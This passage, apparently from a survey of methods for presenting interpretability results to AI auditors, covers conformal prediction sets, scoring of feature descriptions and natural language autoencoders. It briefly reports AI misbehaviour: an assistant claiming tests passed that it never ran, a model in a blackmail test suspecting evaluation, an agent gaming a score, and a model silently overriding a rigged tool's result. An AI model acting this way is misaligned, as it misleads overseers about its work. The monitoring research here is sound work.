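*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 600 people labeled 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Participants saw either no advice, the AI's top prediction with its probability, its top ten predictions with their probabilities, or a conformal prediction set without probabilities. Four of the images were of a kind familiar to the AI, and the researchers distorted the other twelve with effects such as blur, snow and frost.

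Overall accuracy was 41% without advice, 63% with one prediction, 64% with ten and 66% with conformal sets, but results varied widely with the type of image and the size of the set. On hard familiar images with short sets, averaging 8 labels, people were right 74% of the time with the set, 65% with ten predictions and 56% with one. When the sets averaged about 51 labels, accuracy with them fell to 53%. On easy distorted images, accuracy was highest with the single prediction, at 90%, and lowest with the sets, at 80%.

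The most useful results for an overseer come from hard, distorted images, where the AI's top predictions were usually wrong. The table shows how often each display included the right label and how often people chose that label.

| Display | Label shown, sets of about 30 | People correct | Label shown, sets of about 91 | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 23.6% | – | 52.2% |
| One prediction | 0% | 16.9% | 10% | 40.9% |
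| Ten predictions | 60% | 36.3% | 20% | 30.1% |
| Conformal set | 90% | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% |

When the ten predictions contained the right label only a fifth of the time, people did much worse with them than with no advice. A list of possible meanings could do similar harm if it left out the right one, because readers tend to choose from the options listed. Of the people given conformal sets, 48% took all their answers for distorted images from the list. A "none of these" option with its own percentage would at least remind overseers that the list may be incomplete.

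The results don't show whether printing probabilities helps. The conformal sets had no probabilities and were often much longer than ten labels, and either difference could have affected accuracy. The distortions broke the assumption behind the 95% guarantee, although the sets still contained the correct label for about 90% of the hard distorted images in the study.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) gives a cleaner comparison of lists of fixed and varying length. In a preregistered trial, 450 people identified objects in briefly shown photographs, emotions in Reddit comments or types of names in Wikipedia sentences. Some got no help, some got the AI's top three answers, and some got a conformal set, which varied in length. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and neither showed probabilities for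 individual answers.

People did better with conformal sets than with the top three answers in all three tasks, with medium-sized effects of 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. For the Reddit comments, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three answers. In a follow-up with slightly longer conformal sets (averaging 2.77 answers instead of 2.49), accuracy was 56.9%. The sets helped most when they contained a single answer, and they didn't consistently save time.

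PRISM's five descriptions are like the fixed list of three. If the result carries over, a display should give one description when a feature has one clear meaning and several only when the feature needs them. The overseer could then get some idea of how mixed the feature is from the length of the list.

Cresswell and colleagues also found that people with conformal sets chose an answer from the set about as often as they had been told the set would contain the correct answer, such as 92% of the time for the Reddit comments. This match alone doesn't establish good calibration, because it doesn't show whether the sets people rejected were the ones missing the correct answer. People were correct only 59% of the time, so in about a third of cases they chose a wrong answer even though the set contained the correct one. They also saw the correct answer after every trial, feedback that overseers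 rarely get, so they had a chance to learn how reliable the sets were.

People sometimes choose more accurately from a list that is less likely to contain the right answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The expert can tell the second answer from the third, but confuses both with the first. The expert is right 49% of the time when shown all three answers, and 60% of the time when the most likely one is left out.

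That would be a bad trade-off in an audit. The expert's accuracy improves only because the display accepts errors in every case where the first answer is right. If the missing answer were "an assistant states what it represents as false", the auditor would make fewer mistakes overall but would miss every lie.

A trial could show readers the same feature descriptions without numbers, with the accurate share of firings that each description covers, and with the probability that each applies to the particular firing. It would also need a control for the effect of seeing numbers at all. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), which tested rain forecasts and loan decisions, included a group that saw similar probabilities paired with randomly chosen outcomes. A trial with features could similarly show some readers realistic percentages attached to the wrong descriptions. If those readers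 became as confident as the others, the numbers would be raising trust without making it better calibrated.

### What a reader can do with a list or a probability

In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) ask how a perfectly rational reader would use each kind of display. With calibrated probabilities, the reader can work out the expected loss from each action and choose the action with the smallest. Suppose it takes an auditor one hour to investigate a firing, and missing a false statement is as bad as losing 20 hours. Investigating is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a false statement is above 5%. The auditor should therefore investigate firings in assistant turns, where the chance is 84%, and skip the others, where it is 1.8%. In the invented sample, the auditor would investigate 161 of the 1,000 firings and find 135 of the 150 false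 statements.

A list without probabilities doesn't determine a single best action. Hullman and colleagues describe several ways readers might use such a list. Readers might treat every item as equally likely, which would give the invented false statement a 33% chance wherever the firing occurred. They might check whether their own first guess is on the list. Or they might prepare for the worst item, which is the best strategy for limiting the worst-case loss. An auditor who did this would investigate all 1,000 firings, since a false statement is always on the list.

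Readers can also misunderstand the guarantee. A 95% rate is an average over many cases, so a particular list may be much more or much less likely to contain the right answer. This matters most for rare meanings. Stories and fraud together account for 85% of the invented feature's firings, so a display that always listed only those two would meet an 85% guarantee but miss every false statement by an assistant.

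Researchers can adjust the lists so that rare answers are less likely to be left off. In simulations for *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025), one adjustment improved readers' accuracy on the answers they had most often got wrong and only slightly reduced it on those they had found easiest. An auditor could go further and require that certain meanings always stay on the list, however rare.

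Even a well-calibrated probability can mislead a reader who knows something that the calculation left out. An auditor who sees in a log that the tests failed before the assistant reported success should assign a probability above 84%. An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and count the same evidence twice. Raising the 84% because the firing is in an assistant turn would give 99%, but the calculation had already used that fact. Writing "84% of firings in assistant turns" would make this mistake less likely.

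## Showing how well an explanation predicts the feature

A good description should let someone predict when a feature will fire, so researchers score descriptions by how well these predictions match the feature's real activity. A display can show the score beside the label, as in "Deception, 0.80". The score is hard to interpret without knowing which text the researchers tested the description on, because the same description can score 0.85 on one sample and 0.12 on another.

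### Predicting activity token by token

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 then used only a description and a passage to predict how strongly the neuron would fire at each token. This step is called simulation, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

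Suppose a scorer knows only that the invented feature's label is "deception", and predicts its activity on part of a sentence on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | said | Marcus | hiding | his | muddy | boots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 2 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Actual | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The correlation between the two rows is about 0.91, using the formula given earlier for vision neurons.

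Halving every prediction would leave the score unchanged, so a high score means that the scorer got the pattern right, but not necessarily the strengths. A score of 0.80 also doesn't mean that the description is 80% likely to be correct, or that it is correct for 80% of firings, though a reader could easily take it either way.

A random sample of text would contain very few firings, so researchers often mix the passages where a feature fires most strongly with passages chosen at random. In its summary of the work, OpenAI reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. A high score means only that, judging by GPT-4's predictions, the description accounts for most of what the neuron does when it fires strongly. OpenAI warns that these descriptions could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

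### Whole passages and marked words

Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to make a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features this way, with 100 passages each, would cost about $18,700 using Llama 3.1 70B. They proposed two simpler tests that cost about a thirtieth as much. In detection, the scorer predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer predicts whether those are the tokens the feature fires on.

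A gap between a description's fuzzing and detection scores can show what is wrong with it. For example, a feature might fire on the word "the", but only in legal contracts. The description "the word 'the'" would do well on fuzzing, because it correctly identifies the marked tokens, but badly on detection, because almost every English passage contains "the". The description "legal contracts" would do well on detection but badly on fuzzing, because it identifies the right passages without showing which word matters. An overseer who saw only an average of the two scores couldn't tell these descriptions apart.

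Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fit passages of text. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69, compared to 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection). This is some evidence that the scores measure what people mean by a good description. But rating passages one at a time is a poor way to notice that a description also fits a lot of text where the feature doesn't fire.

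### A score of 92.5% on a very rare feature

Suppose a feature fires on 1 token in 1,000. A scorer using its description picks out 90% of the tokens where it fires (the sensitivity) and leaves out 95% of those where it doesn't (the specificity). Their average, the balanced accuracy, is 92.5%.

Now take 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. The feature fires on 100 of them, and the scorer picks out 90. It also picks out 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 tokens. The share of its picks on which the feature really fires is therefore

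$$\frac{90}{90 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.8\%$$

The description hasn't changed, but most of the scores that a display might print depend on how many firings the sample contains:

| Measure | Half the tokens fire | 1 token in 1,000 fires |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Share of firings picked out | 90% | 90% |
| Share of picked tokens that fire | 94.7% | 1.8% |
| Correlation of yes-or-no predictions with firing | 0.85 | 0.12 |

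Ordinary accuracy is no better a guide, because a scorer that always answered "no" would be correct on 99.9% of the tokens in ordinary text, while this scorer would be correct on 95%.

Detection and fuzzing tests usually resemble the first column. To compare ways of writing descriptions, Paulo and colleagues scored each feature on 100 passages where it fired and 100 where it didn't. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which follows Neuronpedia's version of the tests, used 50 of each. Yet Paulo and colleagues also say that a typical SAE feature activates on less than 0.01% of passages.

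A reader should see the 1.8% beside the 90%. A vague description can easily reach 90%, since "English text" would cover nearly all the firings of most features. The 1.8% shows that the description fits about 50 times as much text as the feature fires on, so the feature must be responding to something narrower. Counts may be clearest, as in "picks out 90 of 100 firings, along with 4,995 tokens where the feature doesn't fire".

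The display should also state whether it counts tokens or passages. A 32-token passage has 32 chances to contain a firing, so if firings were scattered independently, about 3% of passages would contain one. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 37% of the scorer's picks would then be correct.

Researchers can't obtain these figures just by adjusting the results of a small balanced test. Suppose the scorer makes no mistakes on 100 randomly chosen tokens where the feature doesn't fire. Its true error rate on such tokens could still be as high as 3% (the upper end of a 95% interval). At that rate, only about 3% of its picks in ordinary text would be right. To be confident that at least half its picks were right, researchers would need to test it on about 3,300 such tokens with no mistakes. A display based on 100 examples should therefore give a range, which will be very wide for a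 rare feature.

### Measures that miss an overly broad description

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) looked for measures that penalize descriptions for being too broad or too narrow. For a neuron that fires on pets, "animal" has perfect recall and "dog" has perfect precision, but a useful measure must score "pet" above both.

They turned this into two tests. Starting with a correct set of labels for which inputs contain a concept, they randomly removed half of the positive labels in one test and added an equal number of false ones in the other. A measure passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in both tests, with both real and idealised neurons.

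Only five of the 18 measures passed. The table shows how some of the measures would behave for a feature that fires on 1 token in 1,000, starting from a description that matches the feature perfectly and scores 1 on every measure. F1 combines the share of firing tokens that the description picks with the share of picked tokens that fire. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of tokens that are both picked and firing, divided by the number that are either.

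| Measure | Description twice as broad | Description half as broad | Passed both tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firings covered | 1.00 | 0.50 | No |
| Share of picks that fire | 0.50 | 1.00 | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.75 | No |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Yes |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | Yes |

Balanced accuracy hardly changes when the description becomes twice as broad, because the extra tokens are a tiny fraction of all the tokens on which the feature doesn't fire. Most failures to detect the extra labels occurred because the neurons rarely fired. When neurons fired on more than 10% of inputs, every measure could detect the extra labels except the share of firings that the description covers.

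Correlation passed when Oikarinen and colleagues calculated it over all the inputs, but failed when they used 25 of the strongest inputs and 25 random ones. For the feature in the table, 25 random tokens have only a 2.5% chance of including one of the wrongly included ones, so the test would usually miss the problem. On neurons whose function the researchers already knew, correlation scored 0.88 with all inputs and 0.66 with the mixed sample, where 1 means that every correct description outscored every incorrect one. The weakness of simulation scoring therefore seems to come more from the choice of text than from the formula. This weakness also helps explain why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in labels with very high simulation scores.

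A measure should at least pass these tests, which check that it reacts correctly to missing and extra labels. Even then, it can give a misleading result if the language model that supplies the labels misunderstands the description.

### Choosing harder counterexamples

Passages chosen at random also make a test too easy. Even with the wrong description "dialogue in crime novels", a scorer would correctly predict that the invented feature does not activate on passages about gardening or football. Close counterexamples would reveal the mistake.

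*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) tests descriptions by deliberately searching for counterexamples. This exposed biases in existing methods, whose descriptions tend to be too broad.

Ma and colleagues also replace the single sentence with a structured description that has separate components, and refine it step by step by exploring a branching tree of alternatives. Both changes improved the descriptions. Each component could also be displayed with its own score. For the invented feature, overseers could see one score for "a character lies in a story" and another for "an assistant states what it represents as false", and so tell which part of the description had support. A single score would mostly reflect the stories, which make up 55% of the sampled firings.

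A later paper, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, shows why this kind of testing matters for abstract labels. It concludes that features that appear to represent reasoning can instead respond to simpler patterns that often occur alongside it. A "deception" feature could have the same problem if it responded to, for example, the tense style novelists use to describe liars.

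Scores on close counterexamples will usually be lower than scores on random passages, so the two aren't comparable. A description that scores 75% on close counterexamples may be better than one that scores 90% on random passages, so a display has to show which kind the researchers used. Neither score measures how often the feature fires in ordinary text when the description predicts it will, since close counterexamples are much more common in the test than in ordinary text.

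Testing in the other direction, by writing new text to match the description as in PRISM's test, can give a very different result. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) ran both tests on features from three language models, with ten features from each of four layers. Neuronpedia's descriptions scored between 0.52 and 0.70 for predicting activity, but between 0.09 and 0.75 for producing text that activated the feature. In one layer of Qwen3-4B, the descriptions scored 0.65 for prediction and 0.09 for producing activating text, so an overseer who saw only the prediction score would have missed a serious problem.

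One of these descriptions was about English negative contractions ending in "n't". When *SAGE* tried "won't" and "don't", the feature didn't fire, and further tests suggested that it responded specifically to "can't". In every layer tested, *SAGE*'s own descriptions scored higher for producing activating text, as expected, since the system refines them by writing text and checking the result.

Testing a description on text written to match it is also biased because, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out, such text can't show how much of the feature's activity the description leaves out. The description "can't" would score well on this test even if the feature also fired on hundreds of other words. It is therefore useful to combine both tests, since written text reveals descriptions that are too broad and sampled firings reveal those that are too narrow.

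### How much the score changes on a second attempt

A display that prints 0.80 implies that another test of the same feature would give a similar number. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* checked this for about 250 features in each of two models by changing one part of the process at a time. To measure consistency, it used the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

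$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

A value of 1 would mean that every feature kept its score, and values below 0.5 count as poor. When the researchers drew a different random set of examples from the same body of text, the value was slightly below zero for simulation in both models, and 0.18 and 0.07 for detection. With either method, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as expected by chance, or less.

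The ICC can also be low because the features in a sample have similar scores, so these figures don't mean that the scores are pure noise. But the scores are too unreliable for an overseer to choose one feature over another because it scored 0.82 and the other 0.76. Averages over many features were much steadier, which may be why the problem is easy to overlook.

Fuzzing had a different weakness, in that its scores changed a lot when the researchers reworded a description. Its ICC was 0.24 in one model and 0.27 in the other, while the ICCs for simulation and detection were between 0.82 and 0.93. This seems at odds with Paulo and colleagues' finding that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, although the two studies used different models and only one repeated the scoring. Until someone repeats both measurements on the same features, neither result is a good reason to rely on fuzzing alone.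 Detection was the steadiest measure overall in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, but the version it used compared top firings with random text and relied on the AUROC, one of the measures that failed the tests for overly broad descriptions.

Even a stable score would measure only how well the words match the feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were fixed at random values, and found the random versions just as interpretable. So a high score isn't evidence that the SAE has found something the model uses.

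A high score also does not show that changing the feature will change the model's behaviour as its description suggests. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs and compared their average detection-style scores with how well their features could steer a model's output. The rank correlation was about 0.30, so in a random pair of SAEs, the one with the higher score was also better for steering about 65% of the time. When the researchers considered only the features most effective for steering, the relationship disappeared.

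### When experts' descriptions score worst

In a 2026 LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared descriptions of 27 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, from three sources. The first was Delphi, EleutherAI's software for automatically writing and scoring descriptions. The second was an AI agent that could write test sentences, change a feature's value and revise its ideas. The third was a group of interpretability researchers, who could do much the same by hand on Neuronpedia.

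The post's summary gives 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. These numbers aren't comparable, because the experts' figure is for detection alone and the other two are averages of three scores. The full results are closer but still put the experts last:

| Source | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
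| AI agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The embedding score is the most revealing, and the experts nearly matched the automated methods on it. To calculate it, a model converts the description and the passages into lists of numbers, and a program checks whether the description is more similar to the passages where the feature fires. The experts' descriptions evidently pointed towards the right passages, and the problem arose when a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to apply them as yes-or-no rules.

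Individual cases support this reading. For one feature, Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert wrote that the feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This covers everything in Delphi's and adds two similar phrases, but it scored 59%. Another expert description scored 30.5%, although it had held up in manual testing. A useless description would score about 50%, so the scorer seems to have applied this one in reverse.

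In a third case, the expert described the model's output, writing that the feature anticipates a next word related to applications, while Delphi described the text that comes before that word. Delphi scored 85.5% and the expert 55%. Detection tests how well a description predicts where the feature fires, so it gives little credit for explaining what the feature does. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are better described by their effects.

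They suggest that all three methods may be close to the highest score the features allow, because many features have no clean one-sentence description. The experts' average doesn't fit this well, since it was 16 points below Delphi's. People's descriptions also don't always score low. OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's, and Paulo and colleagues found that newer models' explanations scored about the same as a human's.

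The result therefore looks more like a fault in the score than in the experts, but the experiment can't confirm this. Parkhamchuk and Payne used their own criteria when they judged the experts' descriptions to be better. If a careful description has so many qualifications that a language model can't apply it, a busy overseer may struggle with it too. The obvious next step is to give people both kinds of description and see which kind helps them predict the feature's activity.

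The experiment also gives reason to be cautious about descriptions optimised for a score. As the researchers adjusted the agent's instructions, its descriptions became more like Delphi's. In one run it reworded its answer 45 times to try to gain two points, without investigating the feature further. A simple script that tried several writing strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both Delphi and the agent. As with PRISM's best-of-five scores, selecting the highest score inflates the result, so a display should take its score from text that was not used to write or choose the description.

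### Three ways to show the result

The simplest display is a bare score. It is quick to read and can help sort a long list, though experts sometimes ignore such scores. Its main drawback is that very different mistakes can produce the same score. The description that picked out 4,995 wrong tokens had a balanced accuracy of 92.5%. A description of the invented feature as "characters lying in stories, or text about fraud" would also score 92.5% if it covered 85% of firings and never fit a passage where the feature is inactive. But it would miss every case of an assistant saying something it represents as false.

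A second display puts the prediction beside the feature's actual activity on particular passages. Here is how it might look for that second description:

| Passage | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| "I was home all night," said Marcus, hiding his muddy boots. | Fires | Fires strongly |
| The firm billed clients for work it never did. | Fires | Fires |
| An assistant reports that all tests passed, though it ran none. | Silent | Fires weakly |
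| The witness had simply misremembered the date. | Silent | Silent |

The auditor can see at once that the only error is in the kind of case that matters most. But a display limited to the feature's strongest firings would leave out the third row. A display would be harder to misread if it showed a random sample of firings and non-firings, then the largest errors under their own heading.

In a third display, the reader sees the description and a passage, predicts whether the feature will fire, and only then sees the answer. This takes longer, but it tests whether the description is useful to that reader, which a language model's score doesn't measure. It also prevents readers from seeing the answer first and deciding that they would have predicted it.

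Nobody seems to have compared these displays for model features, or measured whether any of them makes people's confidence in a description more accurate. People predicted features' activity in several experiments, including the tests of labels and example lists, but the researchers used those predictions to grade the explanations, not to help participants judge them.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), an early study of human prediction, concerns a model's outputs rather than a feature's activity. Hase and Bansal trained models to classify film reviews as positive or negative and to predict people's incomes from census data. In 39 test sessions, students with some background in computing or statistics made 2,166 predictions of what these models would do.

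Participants took two kinds of test. In forward simulation, they studied 16 examples of the model's decisions and predicted its output on new inputs. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an input and the model's output, and predicted what the model would do if some of the words or values changed. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the counterfactual version to evaluate explanations of language models. The equivalent for a feature would be to show people a passage where it fires, edit one phrase, and ask them whether it will still fire.

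Hase and Bansal tried to prevent people from succeeding for the wrong reasons. The explained examples in the forward test differed from the test questions, so the explanations couldn't give away the answers. The model was right on half the inputs and wrong on the other half, so participants couldn't do well by giving the true answer every time. A test with features needs a similar precaution, because a reader could do well by recognising an obvious topic without learning anything from the description.

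Explanations mostly didn't help participants make better predictions. Before seeing any, participants predicted correctly 69.7% of the time in the forward tests and 63.1% in the counterfactual ones. Only two of the five types of explanation produced a statistically significant gain in any grouping of the results. LIME, which lists the factors that most influenced a decision, added 11 points on the income data. Showing the most similar known case added about 10 points in the counterfactual tests. Even these gains are uncertain, because the paper reports 20 such comparisons and about one would reach significance by chance. The margins of error were also wide, so the other types may have had real benefits that the tests didn't detect.

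Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict whether they would answer correctly. On the film reviews, a rating one point higher on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. An explanation that combined several methods was among the highest rated but produced no clear improvement in accuracy. This is a good reason to have overseers make predictions instead of asking them whether a description seems helpful.

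A few predictions can't precisely measure how well a description works. A reader who gets eight out of ten right could have a true success rate from 44% to 97%. Ten predictions are enough to identify a description that doesn't help at all, especially if several of the passages are close counterexamples, but not to choose between two reasonable ones. If half the passages in the exercise activate the feature, readers may also conclude that it fires often. The display can correct this by stating the real rate beside the final result: "You predicted 8 of 10. In ordinary text, this feature fires on 1 token in 1,000."

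## Reading free-text descriptions of a model's state

A feature's description has to cover every occasion on which the feature fires. In a format that spread in 2026, a language model instead reads the whole activation at a single token and writes a few paragraphs about it, without being limited to a fixed dictionary. For the assistant that reports passing tests it never ran, a description might read "software test report; the assistant is claiming success without having run anything". If true, this would be more useful to an auditor than "Deception, 0.80". But it describes one moment in one conversation, so the auditor has no list of other firings to compare it with.

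### From an activation to a paragraph and back

The best-known tool for this is Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). It consists of two language models. The verbalizer (AV) receives an activation $h$ in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor (AR) sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average error of the round trip:

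$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\bigl[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2\bigr]$$

The researchers scale every activation to length 1 first, so a description doesn't have to convey how large the activation was. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

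This is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation $\bar{h}$, and 1 if it is always exactly right.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early experiments the text became garbled while the FVE went up. To prevent this, the researchers start from summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which reads passages of text and writes what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where each passage stops. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activations from the summaries. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and training on the round trip then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

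Claude never sees the activations, so its summaries are guesses based on the text. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) had Claude work a love of Carthage into every summary to test how much of the guesswork survives training. After training on the round trip, only 2 of 1,000 final descriptions mentioned Carthage. Irrelevant content apparently disappears because it takes up space without helping the reconstructor, but another of their experiments shows that false content can survive.

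### Activation oracles and leading questions

An activation oracle is a language model that takes an activation and a question about it, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?", and writes an answer. Researchers train it on activations for which they already know the answer, for example because an earlier instruction told the assistant what to talk about. An NLA doesn't need known answers, because its training compares the reconstruction with the original activation. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists activation oracles among the methods Anthropic tried when assessing the model's alignment.

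An oracle suits an auditor with a specific suspicion, since an NLA may describe the grammar of the sentence instead. But the question can suggest the answer. Given the question "Is the assistant lying?", an oracle can produce a plausible reply without using much information from the activation, whereas an NLA's mention of lying is not prompted by a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. One oracle explained an answer about bypassing electronic locks with an irrelevant theory about memorable brand names. The team's minimal training recipe probably made both problems worse.

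When an NLA's description leaves something out, that is only weak evidence that it's absent from the model's state. In a test where Claude Opus 4.6 had a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to that statement didn't mention the suspicion. An auditor therefore can't treat a description that doesn't mention deception as evidence of honesty.

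### Right about the theme, wrong about the name

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example of an NLA's mistakes. The source text gave the real name of the performer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly indicated that the text was revealing someone's real name, but it offered three invented names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

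Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had another model check each claim against the text. According to Zhang and Turner, 64% of the claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. The false claims were usually related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

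NLAs for smaller, open models seem to do worse. The table's last row comes from *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a 2026 forum post about a single model.

| NLA | Claims counted | Share true or supported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Themes | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Named entities | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Details | 24% |
| Four public NLAs for open models, checked by Lek and colleagues | All | 7% to 24% |
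| Qwen2.5-7B, trained by Zhang and Turner | All that could be checked, with partial credit | 7.6% |
| Qwen 3.6-27B, from the forum post | Names, numbers and quotations | About 10% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the studies used different texts and different language models as judges. Lek and colleagues also count a claim as unsupported if the preceding text neither states nor implies it, so a correct guess about what comes next could count as unsupported.

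More training doesn't reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, the share of unsupported claims rose along with the FVE, and in Zhang and Turner's run the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6%. A different training objective proposed by Lek and colleagues lowered the share of unsupported claims from 78–84% to 61–73%.

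Even so, the descriptions contain a lot of information. When Lek and colleagues gave a language model only a description and ten possible continuations of the text, it picked the real one at least 96% of the time with every public NLA. It was right 98% of the time for a Qwen model, even though 93% of the claims from that model's NLA were unsupported. An overseer who checks only whether a description seems to fit the conversation will therefore accept nearly all of them, along with their false details.

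Repetition is a better guide to whether a claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims about the final token were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens. This may partly reflect the difference in accuracy between themes and details, since a theme is more likely than an invented name to persist from one token to the next.

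### Checking a claim by deleting it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor could be used to check claims automatically. If a claim reflects something in the activation, deleting it should make the reconstruction worse. Deleting true claims did more harm on average than deleting false ones, but the results for individual texts were too noisy to check single claims. Deleting a false claim related to the text also did more harm than deleting an unrelated false one, so a claim that names the wrong king from the right dynasty could pass as partly true.

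Later experiments make the check look even weaker. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time and detected an effect on the reconstruction for only about 2%. Dingeto considers this a lower bound, because the test misses some real effects, and concludes that the score mostly depends on the description's general gist. The forum post reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in a description lowered the FVE by 0.22, while replacing the topics and styles lowered it by only 0.07. The two results may be compatible, since Dingeto changed one claim at a time and the forum post's experiment changed every specific at once. Neither supports using the reconstruction to judge whether a description's claims are true, especially since about 90% of the specifics in the forum post's experiment were false.

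A false name can help the reconstructor if the verbalizer uses it consistently for similar activations. Dingeto found private codes of this kind in small artificial models whose contents were fully known. Claude's NLAs show little sign of such codes. Paraphrasing their descriptions or translating them into French hardly reduced the FVE.

Zhang and Turner give the clearest reason not to treat the FVE as a measure of truth. They told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false, then trained an NLA on them. It reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the normal version, although only 0.7% of its claims were true. This is partly because Claude's false summaries still usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the closing paragraph of each normal summary, which covers the last token, reached 0.67. A high FVE therefore gives an overseer little reason to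 believe the opening paragraphs.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this is built into the method, because a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while explaining it wrongly. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the difference between identifying and explaining by using one NLA's reconstructor as a stand-in for a human overseer. The reconstructor ranked the right description above descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed from the right description in a single claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", it ranked the right one higher 60.2% of the time. That figure is an average over only 35 conversations, and its 95% interval runs from about 47% to 73%, so the reconstructor may have done no better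 than chance.

The reconstructor also had an advantage over any human reader, because the test compared its output with the real activation. But Denamganaï assumes that the original description was true. Given the error rates above, many of the claims were probably false before they were altered, and comparing two false claims should give accuracy near 50%. The experiment may therefore understate how well the reconstructor's output can distinguish true claims from false ones.

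### The tool that returned 492

All these error rates are for claims about the input text, which a reader can check against the text. An auditor cares more about claims about what the model believed or intended, and those have no error rate. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, acknowledges that mistakes about the model's reasoning may be just as real and are harder to catch.

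In one test of Claude Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions told it to report results accurately.

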